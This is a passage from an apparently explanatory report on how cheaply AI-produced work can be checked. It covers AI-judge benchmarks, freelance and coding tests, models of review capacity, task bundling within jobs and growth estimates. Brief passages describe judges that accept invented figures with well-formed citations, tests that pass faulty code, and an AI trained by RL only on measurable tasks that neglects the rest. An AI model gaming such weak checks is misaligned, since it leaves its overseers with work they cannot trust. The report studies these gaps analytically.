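That calculation can't be updated, because more recent GDPval results no longer compare models with people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports ratings from a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In this version, a panel of AI judges compares the models' work with that of other models. The results are Elo ratings, which were developed for chess, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The scale is set so that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a rating of 1600.

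Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 currently leads with an Elo score of 1866. Under the usual Elo formula, its 266-point lead over DeepSeek means the judges would prefer its work about 82% of the time. These scores can't be used to work out how often a professional would accept that work.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor on these tasks, although it did better on most other tests. It also took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for the older model. Astra's work may have been less thorough, or it may have been just as useful but shorter than the judges preferred. Human experts could find out by reviewing a sample, but each comparison would take an hour or more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists many results for professional work but none for GDPval.

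AI judges are also cheap partly because they skip some of the checking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* prints the instructions for grading AA-Briefcase, a test built around business projects that last several weeks. The judge receives the submitted report but not the documents it cites. It is told to check whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, not whether the source supports it, so an invented figure with a well-formed citation could pass. A legal test on the same site does compare each document with its sources, and it gives no credit to work that contains a material fabrication, even if the work meets every criterion in the rubric.

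Some office work can be checked without a judge of either kind. In AutomationBench, a test by the software company Zapier, AI models carry out jobs such as updating customer records across simulated copies of Gmail, Salesforce and other business software. A program then inspects the final state of every application. Each task has objectives the AI must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. A model that breaks a guardrail scores zero on the task. GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on the version that Artificial Analysis runs. The check is nearly free to run because someone wrote out every condition in advance for an invented company.

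### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on a different sample of work, real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% that November, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached about 21%.

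At a success rate of 2.5%, someone would have to examine an average of 40 results to find one as good as a professional's, compared with 2.4 at a success rate of 41.3%. The checking needed per usable project therefore fell by a factor of about 16 in a year, even if each result took as long to examine as before.

Yet the case for checking each result has become stronger. In 2025, a client who rejected every project without looking would have been wrong about one in 40. With Claude Fable 5.2, that client would be wrong about two in five, while a client who accepted every project would mostly receive work that fell short of a professional's. Checking is most useful when the outcome is hard to guess, and the outcomes of these projects will stay hard to guess until success rates are much higher.

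GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both show AI improving quickly at work that only people could grade with any authority. So AI can improve at a task that has no cheap check. The scores don't show how this happened. Developers may have paid experts to grade training attempts or write rubrics, or skills learned on checkable tasks may have carried over to this work. OpenAI mentions training aimed at professional settings, which fits either explanation. The improvement has done little to make grading cheaper, and the shift to AI judges is some evidence that the testers found human grading hard to afford.

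### Passing tests and getting merged

Software is the standard example of checkable work because tests can run automatically, but the tests have been less reliable than one might expect. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading measure of AI coding, uses real problems from open-source projects and tests written by the projects' own programmers. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. AI models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Programmers had already screened the benchmark for such unfair tests, which is why it is called "Verified".

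METR's study of maintainers, described earlier, found the opposite error. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The two findings are compatible, because a set of tests can be too strict about some things and too lenient about others. The errors may even cancel out in the overall score. Suppose that tests pass 50 of 100 changes and fail the other 50, with 15 mistakes in each group. The AI's score of 50% is then correct, although the tests misjudged 30 changes. That may be good enough for a researcher comparing models, but not for a maintainer deciding whether to accept a particular change.

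FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests whether a code change is good enough for a maintainer to merge. Its 132 tasks come from real projects. According to Artificial Analysis, the scoring combines tests with a rubric that an AI model applies, and any change that fails a blocking check scores zero. Good results elsewhere can't offset a serious fault, which makes the scoring closer to how maintainers decide than an average would be. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

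No maintainer looks at the AI's changes during the test, so the score is a prediction of what maintainers would decide. Preparing the test took a lot of work. If each of the 132 tasks took 40 hours, as maintainers spent per task on the original FrontierCode, the total was 5,280 hours, or about two and a half working years. Tests also need upkeep. When Terminal-Bench, which has AI do technical work through typed commands, recently moved from version 4.0 to 4.1, its 66 tasks stayed the same and only the programs that score them changed, according to Artificial Analysis.

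Software is still easy to check compared with other work. Running a test takes seconds and catches many faults that a person would take hours to find. But a rater who gives programming full marks for ease of checking because tests exist is rating only whether the code runs, and the people who use and maintain the code also care about things tests seldom cover.

### Work that produces and work that judges

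Checking can also take up more of people's time, because AI can produce more drafts, changes and reports than people did before. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates execution, which means producing a first version of an output, from evaluation, which means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use. Writing code and entering data are examples of execution, while auditing accounts and approving a loan are examples of evaluation.

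A language model scored all 19,265 O\*NET task statements from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution) without seeing the occupation's title. The scale ignores how routine a task is, so non-routine work such as complex surgery counts as execution, and routine work such as comparing a document with a fixed standard counts as evaluation. Each occupation's execution score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double. The mean across occupations is 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.62 for white-collar occupations. Underwriters and financial examiners lean towards evaluation, while programmers and mathematicians lean towards execution.

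Gan warns that the score counts task statements, not time or money. It also doesn't measure how hard it is to check what the execution produces, so a payroll run and a merger strategy can both score high on execution. These figures therefore should not be read as the share of work that needs checking and the share that consists of checking.

To test whether people agreed with the language model's scores, Gan had four people independently score 200 randomly chosen statements. Any two people's scores differed by 24 points on average, and pairs agreed on whether a statement was execution, evaluation or mixed 58% of the time. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of all four people's scores, and they predicted the average of any three people's scores better than the fourth person's did.

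The model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a typical human scorer, but human scorers differ in how high they score overall. Given the same statements and definitions, one person's scores averaged 55.5 and another's 74.3. Depending on which scorer they relied on, an economist would conclude that either nearly half or a quarter of the listed work leans towards judging. Two language models' scores on a separate sample correlated at 0.99, so their agreement didn't reveal how much people disagree.

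### What happened to jobs

If AI takes over execution and leaves judgment to people, occupations that involve more execution should have started to grow more slowly than others as AI spread after 2022. Gan finds that white-collar occupations of this kind grew more slowly after 2022, but also in every earlier period since 2012. From 2022 to 2025, an occupation one standard deviation heavier in execution grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly, which is about the same gap as from 2016 to 2019. Gan could have detected only a large change with this data, so a modest effect of AI may have gone unnoticed.

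The pattern also has other explanations. Most of it comes from differences between broad occupational groups, such as office support and management, and within those groups it shrinks by about four-fifths and is no longer statistically significant. Gan also compared the same occupation across industries that had used AI to different degrees before 2022. One measure of earlier AI use gave a significant result for 2022 to 2025, but the estimate for 2016 to 2019 was about as large, though imprecise. A second measure gave no significant result.

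Young workers in execution-heavy occupations did not fare worse than older ones after 2022, but this comparison covers only people who were working or looking for work, so it would miss graduates who never got into the occupation. Average wages rose faster in execution-heavy occupations, which might mean that the lowest-paid workers left first. There is no good evidence in the employment data that judging has already become the scarce part of white-collar work, but a shortage of checking could build up inside firms without changing the number of jobs.

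### When output doubles

Gan's model of that shortage fits in one line. Let *m* be the share of checking that software can do at any volume, *V* the human time available for checking, κ the human time needed per output, and *G* the number of outputs. Then

checked share = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* ÷ (κ × *G*),

up to a maximum of 1. In Gan's example, software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If output doubles and the people have no more time than before, it falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. If software could do all the checking, the share would stay at 100%. For a firm that starts with 100 outputs a week, the example works out as follows.

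| | Before | After output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 200 |
| Checked by software | 20 | 40 |
| Checked by people | 40 | 40 |
| Unchecked | 40 | 120 |
| Checked share | 60% | 40% |

The firm now checks 80 pieces of work instead of 60, but the amount it leaves unchecked has tripled. To get back to checking 60% of its work without more staff, it could halve the time each check takes or raise the share that software can check from 20% to 47%.

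In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues automated part of the checking by instructing GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. This removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs and cut the share of slide files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. The inspection and other changes, such as choosing the best of four attempts, together raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. Reviewers no longer had to look for black squares, but they still had to check the content.

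The equation leaves out how often unchecked work is wrong and how people choose what to check. If reviewers can tell which 120 pieces are safe to accept unchecked, the firm may lose very little. The equation also holds the supply of human checking fixed, which is plausible for a few months but less so for a few years.

Gan looks at peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that has records of both submissions and reviews. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. With fixed reviewing capacity, the equation would imply a collapse in coverage, but the number of reviews rose 16-fold, and papers have received about four each since 2021. The conference found more reviewers, in part by requiring from 2025 that each submission have an author who had registered to review. The strain may have affected the reviews. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439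 in 2026, and reviewers became slightly less confident in their verdicts, although most of that decline had happened by 2023.

ICLR also shows that software doesn't always check the work it could check. About half of the submissions rest on benchmark results, which someone could in principle confirm by rerunning the code, and about an eighth rest on proofs that a reader must follow. As submissions grew, the link between a paper's review scores and its later citations weakened by about the same amount for both kinds. If reruns had reduced the reviewers' work, the link should have weakened less for the benchmark papers. Gan's explanation is that the conference has people read both kinds and doesn't rerun anything, so *m* is close to zero whatever the paper contains.

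The supply of people who can check work might shrink over decades. People often learn to judge work by doing it, and Gan reasons that if AI does the junior work, fewer people will become good senior reviewers. The decline would start only when the missing juniors would have become senior, and in Gan's illustration it takes about 21 more years to reach half its eventual size. Nobody can test this yet, and it assumes that people won't find another way to learn.

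### Two studies of programmers

AI has increased output most clearly in programming, which makes it a first test of whether checking is a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer doubled, and the share of changes later reversed did not rise.

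This seems to contradict the prediction that doubling output leaves more work unchecked. Automated tests may do most of the checking in software, in which case the equation predicts little harm. Reviewers may also have worked longer hours or used AI to help them. The result is good evidence that a firm can double its code output without an obvious rise in the failure rate, but weaker evidence that checking kept pace, because a faulty change is reversed only if someone notices the fault. Suppose that 4% of changes used to be faulty and colleagues noticed half of them, so that 2% were reversed. If 8% are now faulty and colleagues notice a quarter, the figure is still 2%. Gan makes the same point about retracted papers, whose number depends on how many faults exist, how many of them people find, and how often anyone acts on them.

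MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that looked at finished products as well as coding. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Something between writing code and releasing it absorbed most of the extra effort.

Checking could be the reason, and Gan's equation can reproduce the numbers. Suppose that, of every 60 changes checked, software checked 10 and people checked 50. When activity rises by 180%, software checks 28 and people still check 50, so the total rises by 30% to 78. But the same arithmetic fits any human step that takes a fixed amount of time, such as deciding which features to build or agreeing on a release date. Some of the extra activity may also have been smaller or less useful changes. The download figure suggests a further limit, since users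 need only so much new software, however well it is checked.

He et al. measured faults that people noticed, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured final output. Neither result isolates the time spent checking. A firm could do that by comparing how long finished changes wait for a reviewer before and after it adopts AI, using records most software teams already keep. If checking is the bottleneck, waits should grow, with the largest increase for the changes that automated tests cover least.

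## Allowing for jobs that mix checkable and uncheckable tasks

Reviewing code takes up only part of a programmer's week, and most other jobs also combine work that is cheap to check with work that isn't. The overall share of checkable tasks doesn't show how individual jobs combine the two. If 50% of tasks are checkable, half of all jobs might consist entirely of checkable tasks, or every job might be half checkable.

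Suppose a service needs equal amounts of checkable and uncheckable work from 100 people, and AI takes over all the checkable work at almost no cost. If 50 people did only checkable work, they lose their jobs. Output stays the same at first because the other 50 can't do more uncheckable work, and it rises only as the displaced people learn to do it. If all 100 people had split their week evenly between the two, each could spend the freed half on uncheckable work they already know how to do, so output could double with nobody leaving. But if customers wanted no more of the service, the employer could dismiss half the staff.

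Employers also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than the first. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves the workers' salaries if that task is their whole job, but it still needs them if 19 other tasks remain. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure to AI.

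### How much occupations mix their tasks

The RL Feasibility Index offers some evidence that mixed jobs are common. Its scores have a standard deviation of 28.9 points across tasks but only 18.5 across occupations. The top quarter of tasks score 56.9 or more, while the top quarter of occupations score 42.0 or more. The highest-scoring occupation, data entry keyers, reaches only 76 out of 100.

If the tasks within each occupation were identical, scores would vary as much across occupations as across tasks. If tasks were instead assigned to occupations at random, twenty to each, the standard deviation across occupations would be about 28.9 ÷ √20, or 6.5. The actual standard deviation across occupations is between these extremes. Comparing its square with the square of the standard deviation across tasks suggests that roughly 41% of the variation in task scores is between occupations and 59%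 is within them.

This doesn't tell us what fraction of a typical job is checkable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink attribute the narrower spread to occupations that mix physical and non-physical tasks, and physical tasks score zero however easy they are to check. An occupation's score, like the index's overall average, isn't the percentage of tasks that are checkable. An occupation with twenty tasks that each score 50 has the same average as one with ten tasks at 100 and ten at zero, but if a task must score at least 60 to count as checkable, the first has no checkable tasks and the second has ten.

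### An accountant's tasks, one by one

To find what fraction of a job can be checked cheaply, an estimator has to go through its tasks. O\*NET OnLine's *Accountants and Auditors* lists 29 tasks. In this example, another accountant in the same firm checks the work to decide whether to accept it, using the same records and today's software. A check is cheap if it takes at most a fifth as long as the work did and misses at most one serious error in twenty. The marks below are judgements, since nobody has timed these checks. "Mixed" means that a task statement combines checkable and uncheckable work.

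| Task (shortened) | Checkable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Process invoices | Yes | Software matches each invoice to an order and a delivery note |
| Compute taxes and prepare returns | Yes | A reviewer compares entries with documents, and software repeats the arithmetic |
| Prepare adjusting journal entries | Yes | Each entry must balance and have a supporting document |
| Reconcile accounts | Yes | The balances either agree or don't |
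| Set up accounts and assign entries to them | Yes | A reviewer can compare a sample with the firm's rules |
| Inspect cash and securities | Yes | A second person can recount a sample |
| Compare inventory with the ledger | Yes | A second person can recount a few shelves |
| Audit payroll records for premiums and taxes | Yes | The amounts follow from the records by fixed rules |
| Write up audit findings | Yes | A reviewer can trace each finding to the working papers |
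| Report on the firm's finances | Yes | Every figure comes from the ledger |
| Report audit results and recommend changes | Mixed | The results are traceable, but the advice may take years to prove itself |
| Prepare or examine financial records | Mixed | Records must balance, but an examination that finds nothing leaves little to check |
| Develop accounting systems | Mixed | Test transactions reveal recording errors but not whether the system suits the firm |
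| Determine tax liability | Mixed | Software can repeat the arithmetic, but experts may value an asset differently |
| Develop budgets and compare them with costs | Mixed | The comparison is arithmetic, but the budget is a judgement |
| Prepare annual reports and assess financial condition | Mixed | The statements must match the ledger, but the assessment is a judgement |
| Look for fraud, waste and weak controls | No | Only another search can confirm a clean result |
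| Inspect books and systems for efficiency | No | A reviewer would have to inspect them again |
| Supervise audits and set their scope | No | Too narrow a scope shows only when a problem surfaces |
| Confer with company officials | No | A conversation leaves little to inspect |
| Evaluate systems and recommend controls | No | A weakness may stay hidden until someone exploits it |
| Examine records and interview workers | No | Nobody knows what a better interview would have revealed |
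| Project revenues and expenses | No | The results arrive months or years later |
| Examine whether management follows the firm's objectives | No | Reviewers have no common standard |
| Audit taxpayers | No | A colleague would have to repeat the audit |
| Advise clients on pay, benefits and estate plans | No | An estate plan may face its first test decades later |
| Direct record-keeping staff | No | Good staff can hide poor supervision |
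| Audit new systems before launch | No | The answer comes after launch |
| Review data on assets, debts and income | No | A review that finds nothing leaves nothing to inspect |

Ten tasks are checkable, six are mixed and thirteen are uncheckable. The checkable share is 34% if none of the mixed tasks count and 55% if all of them do. Some of the marks are open to dispute. For example, an adjusting entry for bad debts depends on a guess about which customers will pay. Changing one mark moves the share by about 3 percentage points.

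Many of the thirteen uncheckable tasks are searches, and how much work it takes to check a search depends on what it finds. If an auditor reports a fraud, a colleague can look at the evidence in minutes, but the colleague can confirm a report of no fraud only by searching again. A rater who relied on accounting's reputation for clear rules and exact figures would probably mark too many of these tasks as checkable.

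O\*NET is still collecting data for this occupation, and O\*NET OnLine gives no importance ratings that could serve as weights. Voorhees Center's *Accountants and Auditors* still lists some ratings from 2022. Reporting audit results with recommendations scored 91 out of 100, and looking for fraud, inspecting the books and supervising audits each scored 90. None of these four tasks is fully checkable, so weighting by importance might lower the checkable share. But accountants do three of the four only a few times a year, so weighting by frequency might raise it.

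The list also combines several jobs, so the share of checkable tasks in one person's job can differ widely from the occupation's 34%. A general accountant might do six of the tasks: adjusting entries, reconciling accounts, assigning entries, reporting on finances, budgeting and processing invoices. Five of these, or 83%, are checkable. An internal auditor might do nine: writing up findings, recommending changes, looking for fraud, inspecting books, supervising audits, evaluating systems, interviewing workers, examining objectives and auditing new systems. One of these, or 11%, is checkable.

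### What keeps tasks in one job

Even when checkable tasks are easy to identify, firms don't hand them all to someone else or to software, partly because doing one task makes a person better at another. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, but the programmer needs twice as long to debug code they didn't write, the work takes as long as before. *Workflows and Automation* models this effect and finds that automating the first few tasks in a closely related group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of the automatable tasks to stay productive at the others. Automating the rest of the group adds more, because workers can then stop doing those tasks.

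The example matters for ratings because debugging is a way of checking. A program can take much less effort to check for the person who wrote it than for anyone else. If a rater assumes that the checker already knows the work, the rating may therefore hold only when the same person does the work and checks it.

Passing work between people also takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job's cost as the combined skill its tasks require, multiplied by the time they take. In its example, three tasks require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Three specialists cost 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, while giving the first two tasks to one person raises the total to 16. But if handing over work takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second, three specialists cost 18.5, and giving the first two tasks to one person costs 18.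 The firm then saves money by hiring a more versatile person, even though that person's skills are partly idle.

Responsibility is another reason jobs are hard to split into separate tasks. If three people each did part of an audit that missed a fraud, each could blame the others. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises a talk in which the economist Luis Garicano lists joint measurement of outcomes among the forces that hold jobs together. A hospital can see whether a patient recovered, for example, but often can't tell how much the diagnosis, the explanation or the follow-up contributed. Rating those tasks separately assumes someone can measure each one's contribution.

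Tasks also belong together when a mistake in one spoils the others. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, treats the quality of the whole as the product of the quality of its steps. If a job has ten steps and each independently goes right 95% of the time, the whole job goes right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If five of the steps are checkable and checking makes them perfect, the rate rises to about 77% (0.95⁵), and all the remaining failures come from the other five steps.

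*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends the model to a worker who can spend the time freed by automation on the remaining tasks. In Imas's version, doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. Suppose a worker does ten tasks at quality *q*, and machines take over five of them at quality θ. Output changes from *q*¹⁰ to θ⁵ × (2*q*)⁵, so it rises whenever θ is more than half of *q*. Machines can therefore raise output even if they do their tasks worse than the worker did, because the worker does the other five twice as well.

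Doubling is too generous an assumption for many jobs. A step that already goes right 95% of the time can't become twice as reliable, so extra attention to the five unchecked steps could raise the success rate from 77% to at most 100%. But Gans and Goldfarb's main warning doesn't depend on the exact size of the effect. They argue that when tasks depend on one another, indices that simply average task ratings overstate how many workers AI will displace, and a checkable share is the same kind of average.

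*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues, which found that higher average exposure to AI reduces firms' demand for labour. But exposure concentrated in a few tasks can increase demand, because workers move to the remaining tasks. Two jobs with the same average exposure could therefore have different prospects.

### Rewarding the part that can be measured

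Mixed jobs also make it hard for an employer to reward good work, a problem Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. Effort on either task is tiring, so working harder at one makes it harder to work at the other. Without a bonus, a reasonably conscientious employee puts some effort into both. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other, and the employer can't offer a matching bonus for results that nobody can measure. If the employer needs both tasks done well, the best contract may have a weak bonus or none at all.

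Suppose an accountant spends 20 hours a week on invoices, worth $40 an hour to the firm, and 20 hours looking for fraud, worth $80 an hour. A bonus for each invoice leads the accountant to move 10 hours from fraud to invoices. A manager who judged the accountant by invoices would think the bonus had worked, because their number rises by half. But each week the firm gains $400 from the extra invoice work and loses $800 from the reduced fraud work, even before it pays the bonus.

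Employees who know that only the checkable 80% of their job counts are likely to neglect the other 20%. It would therefore be a mistake to treat such a job as one that an employer can judge almost completely. This also helps explain why many people whose output is easy to count receive a fixed wage. An AI system can likewise neglect the uncheckable part of a job if its developer trains it by RL on only the checkable part. For example, a system rewarded only for processing invoices gains nothing by stopping to question a suspicious supplier.

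Holmström and Milgrom's result depends on the tasks competing for effort. When doing one task well makes the other easier, as with writing and debugging code, a bonus for the measured task can improve both. They also pointed out that employers can regroup tasks, putting the measurable ones in a job with strong bonuses and the others in a job with a fixed wage.

### When jobs come apart

Many firms split jobs this way, sending payroll to an outside company and keeping the decisions about whom to hire and what to pay. An accounting firm could give the ten checkable tasks to a service centre and leave the other nineteen with its senior staff. The share of checkable tasks would stay at 34%, but one job would now be 100% checkable and the other would have no fully checkable tasks. Employers therefore partly choose how checkable work is spread across jobs, and they may choose differently once AI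 makes some of the tasks cheap to perform.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that AI's effect on a job depends on how costly it is to separate the job's tasks. In its two-task model, AI can either assist with one task inside a job or do that task alone while a person does the other. In a weak bundle, where separating the tasks costs little, AI takes over its task and the job becomes narrower. Workers can then lose out if lower prices don't bring in enough extra demand. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but the person stays, and bundling protects workers' share of the revenue.

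Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano's examples of work AI can already take over include writing a function for a well-specified program and drafting a routine contract clause. The jobs of nurses and store managers are harder to split into separate tasks. In a talk summarised by Markus' Academy, Garicano expects jobs made up of clean, verifiable tasks to remain a few percent of the total, though the summary gives no calculation. This low figure is compatible with the much higher task shares derived earlier, since most checkable tasks could belong to mixed jobs.

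Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle. Ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, there are now more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet demand for radiologists has risen. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. The ageing population has also raised demand, so the case doesn't show how much protection bundling alone provides.

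The history of telephone switching suggests that even strong bundles can eventually be automated. Telephone operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) describes how the company took nearly a century to automate their work, even though inventors had developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s. The work was easy to check, since callers knew at once whether they had reached the right person, but it was difficult to automate because it was tied to almost every other part of the business.

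Firms may split jobs into separate tasks faster when they standardise how work passes between people and machines. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models tasks that lose some context whenever they change hands. AI that reduces this loss can lead firms to regroup tasks even if it automates none of them, and standard interfaces can make the change abrupt. In the model, combining tasks in one job may also protect only the senior worker. For example, an auditor who can have AI reconcile the accounts might keep a secure job while the junior who used to reconcile them loses theirs.

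Redesign can also reduce the number of checks. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist needs to check only the report. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, each check takes 30 minutes, and the AI repeats any work that fails. Checking every step takes 3 × 30 ÷ 0.9 = 100 minutes on average. Checking only the report takes 30 ÷ 0.9³, or about 41 minutes, even though a complete run fails more often than a single step.

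A step that takes a lot of work to check by itself may therefore not need a separate check. However, the model assumes that the data scientist can tell from the report whether the whole run succeeded. The report could be clear and consistent but still wrong if the AI used last year's sales figures.

The order of the tasks matters as well as their number. Demirer and colleagues found that, among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, AI does less of the work where those tasks are scattered. A language model supplied the task order, so the result depends partly on how accurate that order is. Peyman Shahidi, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that a single task that is very hard for AI can undermine the whole operation. An estimator could mark fifteen of a job's twenty tasks as checkable, but if the other five are spread evenly among them, a firm could hand over little of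 the job in one piece.

### What happens to the work that remains

When part of a job disappears, the rest may require more expertise or less. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes how David Autor and Neil Thompson use this difference to explain why wages and employment can move in opposite directions. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left mostly with unusual cases, problem-solving and talking to clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people qualify for it, so employment can rise while wages fall.

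The checkable tasks in a job may need more or less expertise than the rest, depending on the occupation. Processing invoices needs less training than advising on an estate, so automating the checkable part of accounting would probably leave more demanding work. But taxi drivers once took years to learn the streets, and a passenger could easily tell whether the driver had found the address. Satellite navigation removed the expert part of that job and opened it to more people. A checkable share of 50% is therefore not enough to predict whether the remaining work will be better or worse paid.

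AI may also affect workers in the same occupation differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) models workers with a separate skill level for each task. When AI takes over one task, skill at the remaining tasks matters more, so an accountant who is slow at reconciling accounts but good with clients may gain. Freund and Mann project that moderate exposure to generative AI benefits workers on average, though this projection comes from their model, not observed wages.

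Automation may also stop partway through a single task. Li and colleagues model a firm that chooses how accurate its AI should be. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to let AI handle part of a task and keep people for the rest. They applied the model to 420 computer vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts to determine how accurately each task must be done. For a single firm, the work worth automating accounted for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The proportion was much higher when one AI system could serve the whole economy, because many users would share its development cost.

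These results cover computer vision, and language models may have different costs. But they show that people can still be employed to do a task that passes every test of checkability. Checking a product photograph for a scratch takes seconds, yet a small manufacturer might find it cheaper to pay an inspector for the difficult cases than to train a system to handle all of them.

### Reporting how the tasks are spread

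An estimator can report the mixture with three figures. A hypothetical accounting department of 100 people illustrates them. It employs 50 of the general accountants and 30 of the internal auditors described earlier. The other 20 are tax specialists, who determine tax liability, audit taxpayers, prepare returns and advise clients. Everyone earns the same salary and divides their time equally among their tasks, and mixed tasks count as uncheckable.

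| Job | People | Checkable tasks | Checkable share of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| General accountant | 50 | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Internal auditor | 30 | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Tax specialist | 20 | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The first figure is the task share, here 0.5 × 83% + 0.3 × 11% + 0.2 × 25%, or 50%. The second is the distribution across jobs. Half the staff have jobs that are 83% checkable and the rest have jobs that are at most 25% checkable, so nobody has a job near the average.

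The third figure is the share of jobs above a stated cut-off. Half of the department's jobs qualify at a cut-off of 80%, but none do at 90%. If the mixed tasks count as checkable, the general accountants reach 100% and half the jobs qualify at either cut-off. The estimator should therefore give results for at least two cut-offs and for both treatments of mixed tasks. A high cut-off suits a forecast of which jobs might disappear entirely, while the task share is enough to estimate how much working time is at stake.

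These figures should describe individual workers where possible. O\*NET alone would put all 100 people in one occupation that is 34% checkable. A survey like Bick and colleagues' could show how they differ.

The distribution also needs a date, because employers may later divide tasks among jobs differently. Gans warns that studies that keep occupational boundaries fixed can miss much of automation's effect on workers. If the estimator publishes each task's mark as well as the totals, others can regroup the tasks when jobs change.

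## Going from the share to economic growth

To estimate how much more an economy could produce if AI did all its checkable work for almost nothing, an economist needs both the checkable share and an assumption about how tasks combine into finished goods and services. Under different assumptions, a checkable share of 50% can mean a third more output or sixteen times as much.

### Multiplying the share by the saving

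The simplest method uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When costs fall by a small amount in one part of the economy,

productivity gain = that part's share of GDP × cost saving.

Suppose haulage accounts for 10% of GDP and hauliers cut their costs by 20%. The country can then produce everything it did before with 2% fewer resources.

Acemoglu used the theorem to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital, over ten years. He started with the tasks exposed to AI, about 20% of the wage bill, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of them within the decade. That comes to 4.6%, which he treated as a share of GDP. Two experiments had found that AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of a task,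 so the total saving is 14.4%. For hard-to-learn tasks, he assumed about a quarter of that, 3.7%. By his classification, easy-to-learn tasks make up 3.3% of GDP and hard-to-learn tasks 1.3%, so the gain over the whole decade is

3.3% × 0.144 + 1.3% × 0.037 ≈ 0.53%.

(The rounded figures give 0.52%, and the unrounded ones give 0.53%.) If all the affected tasks were easy to learn, the gain would be 4.6% × 0.144, or 0.66%. If all were hard, it would be 0.17%. The classification can therefore change the forecast by a factor of about four. The 4.6% could vary more, as the next table shows. Its second row assumes that firms automate all exposed tasks, and its third replaces his 20% with Bouquet and Sheffi's 52%.

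| Share of GDP affected | Gain if all tasks are hard | Gain with Acemoglu's split | Gain if all tasks are easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.17% | 0.53% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 52% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 7.5% |

Even if every task in the bottom row is hard, the gain is more than three times Acemoglu's forecast. Checkability would matter more directly if firms refused to automate anything they couldn't check, though dropping the hard tasks from his sum altogether only lowers it from 0.53% to 0.48%.

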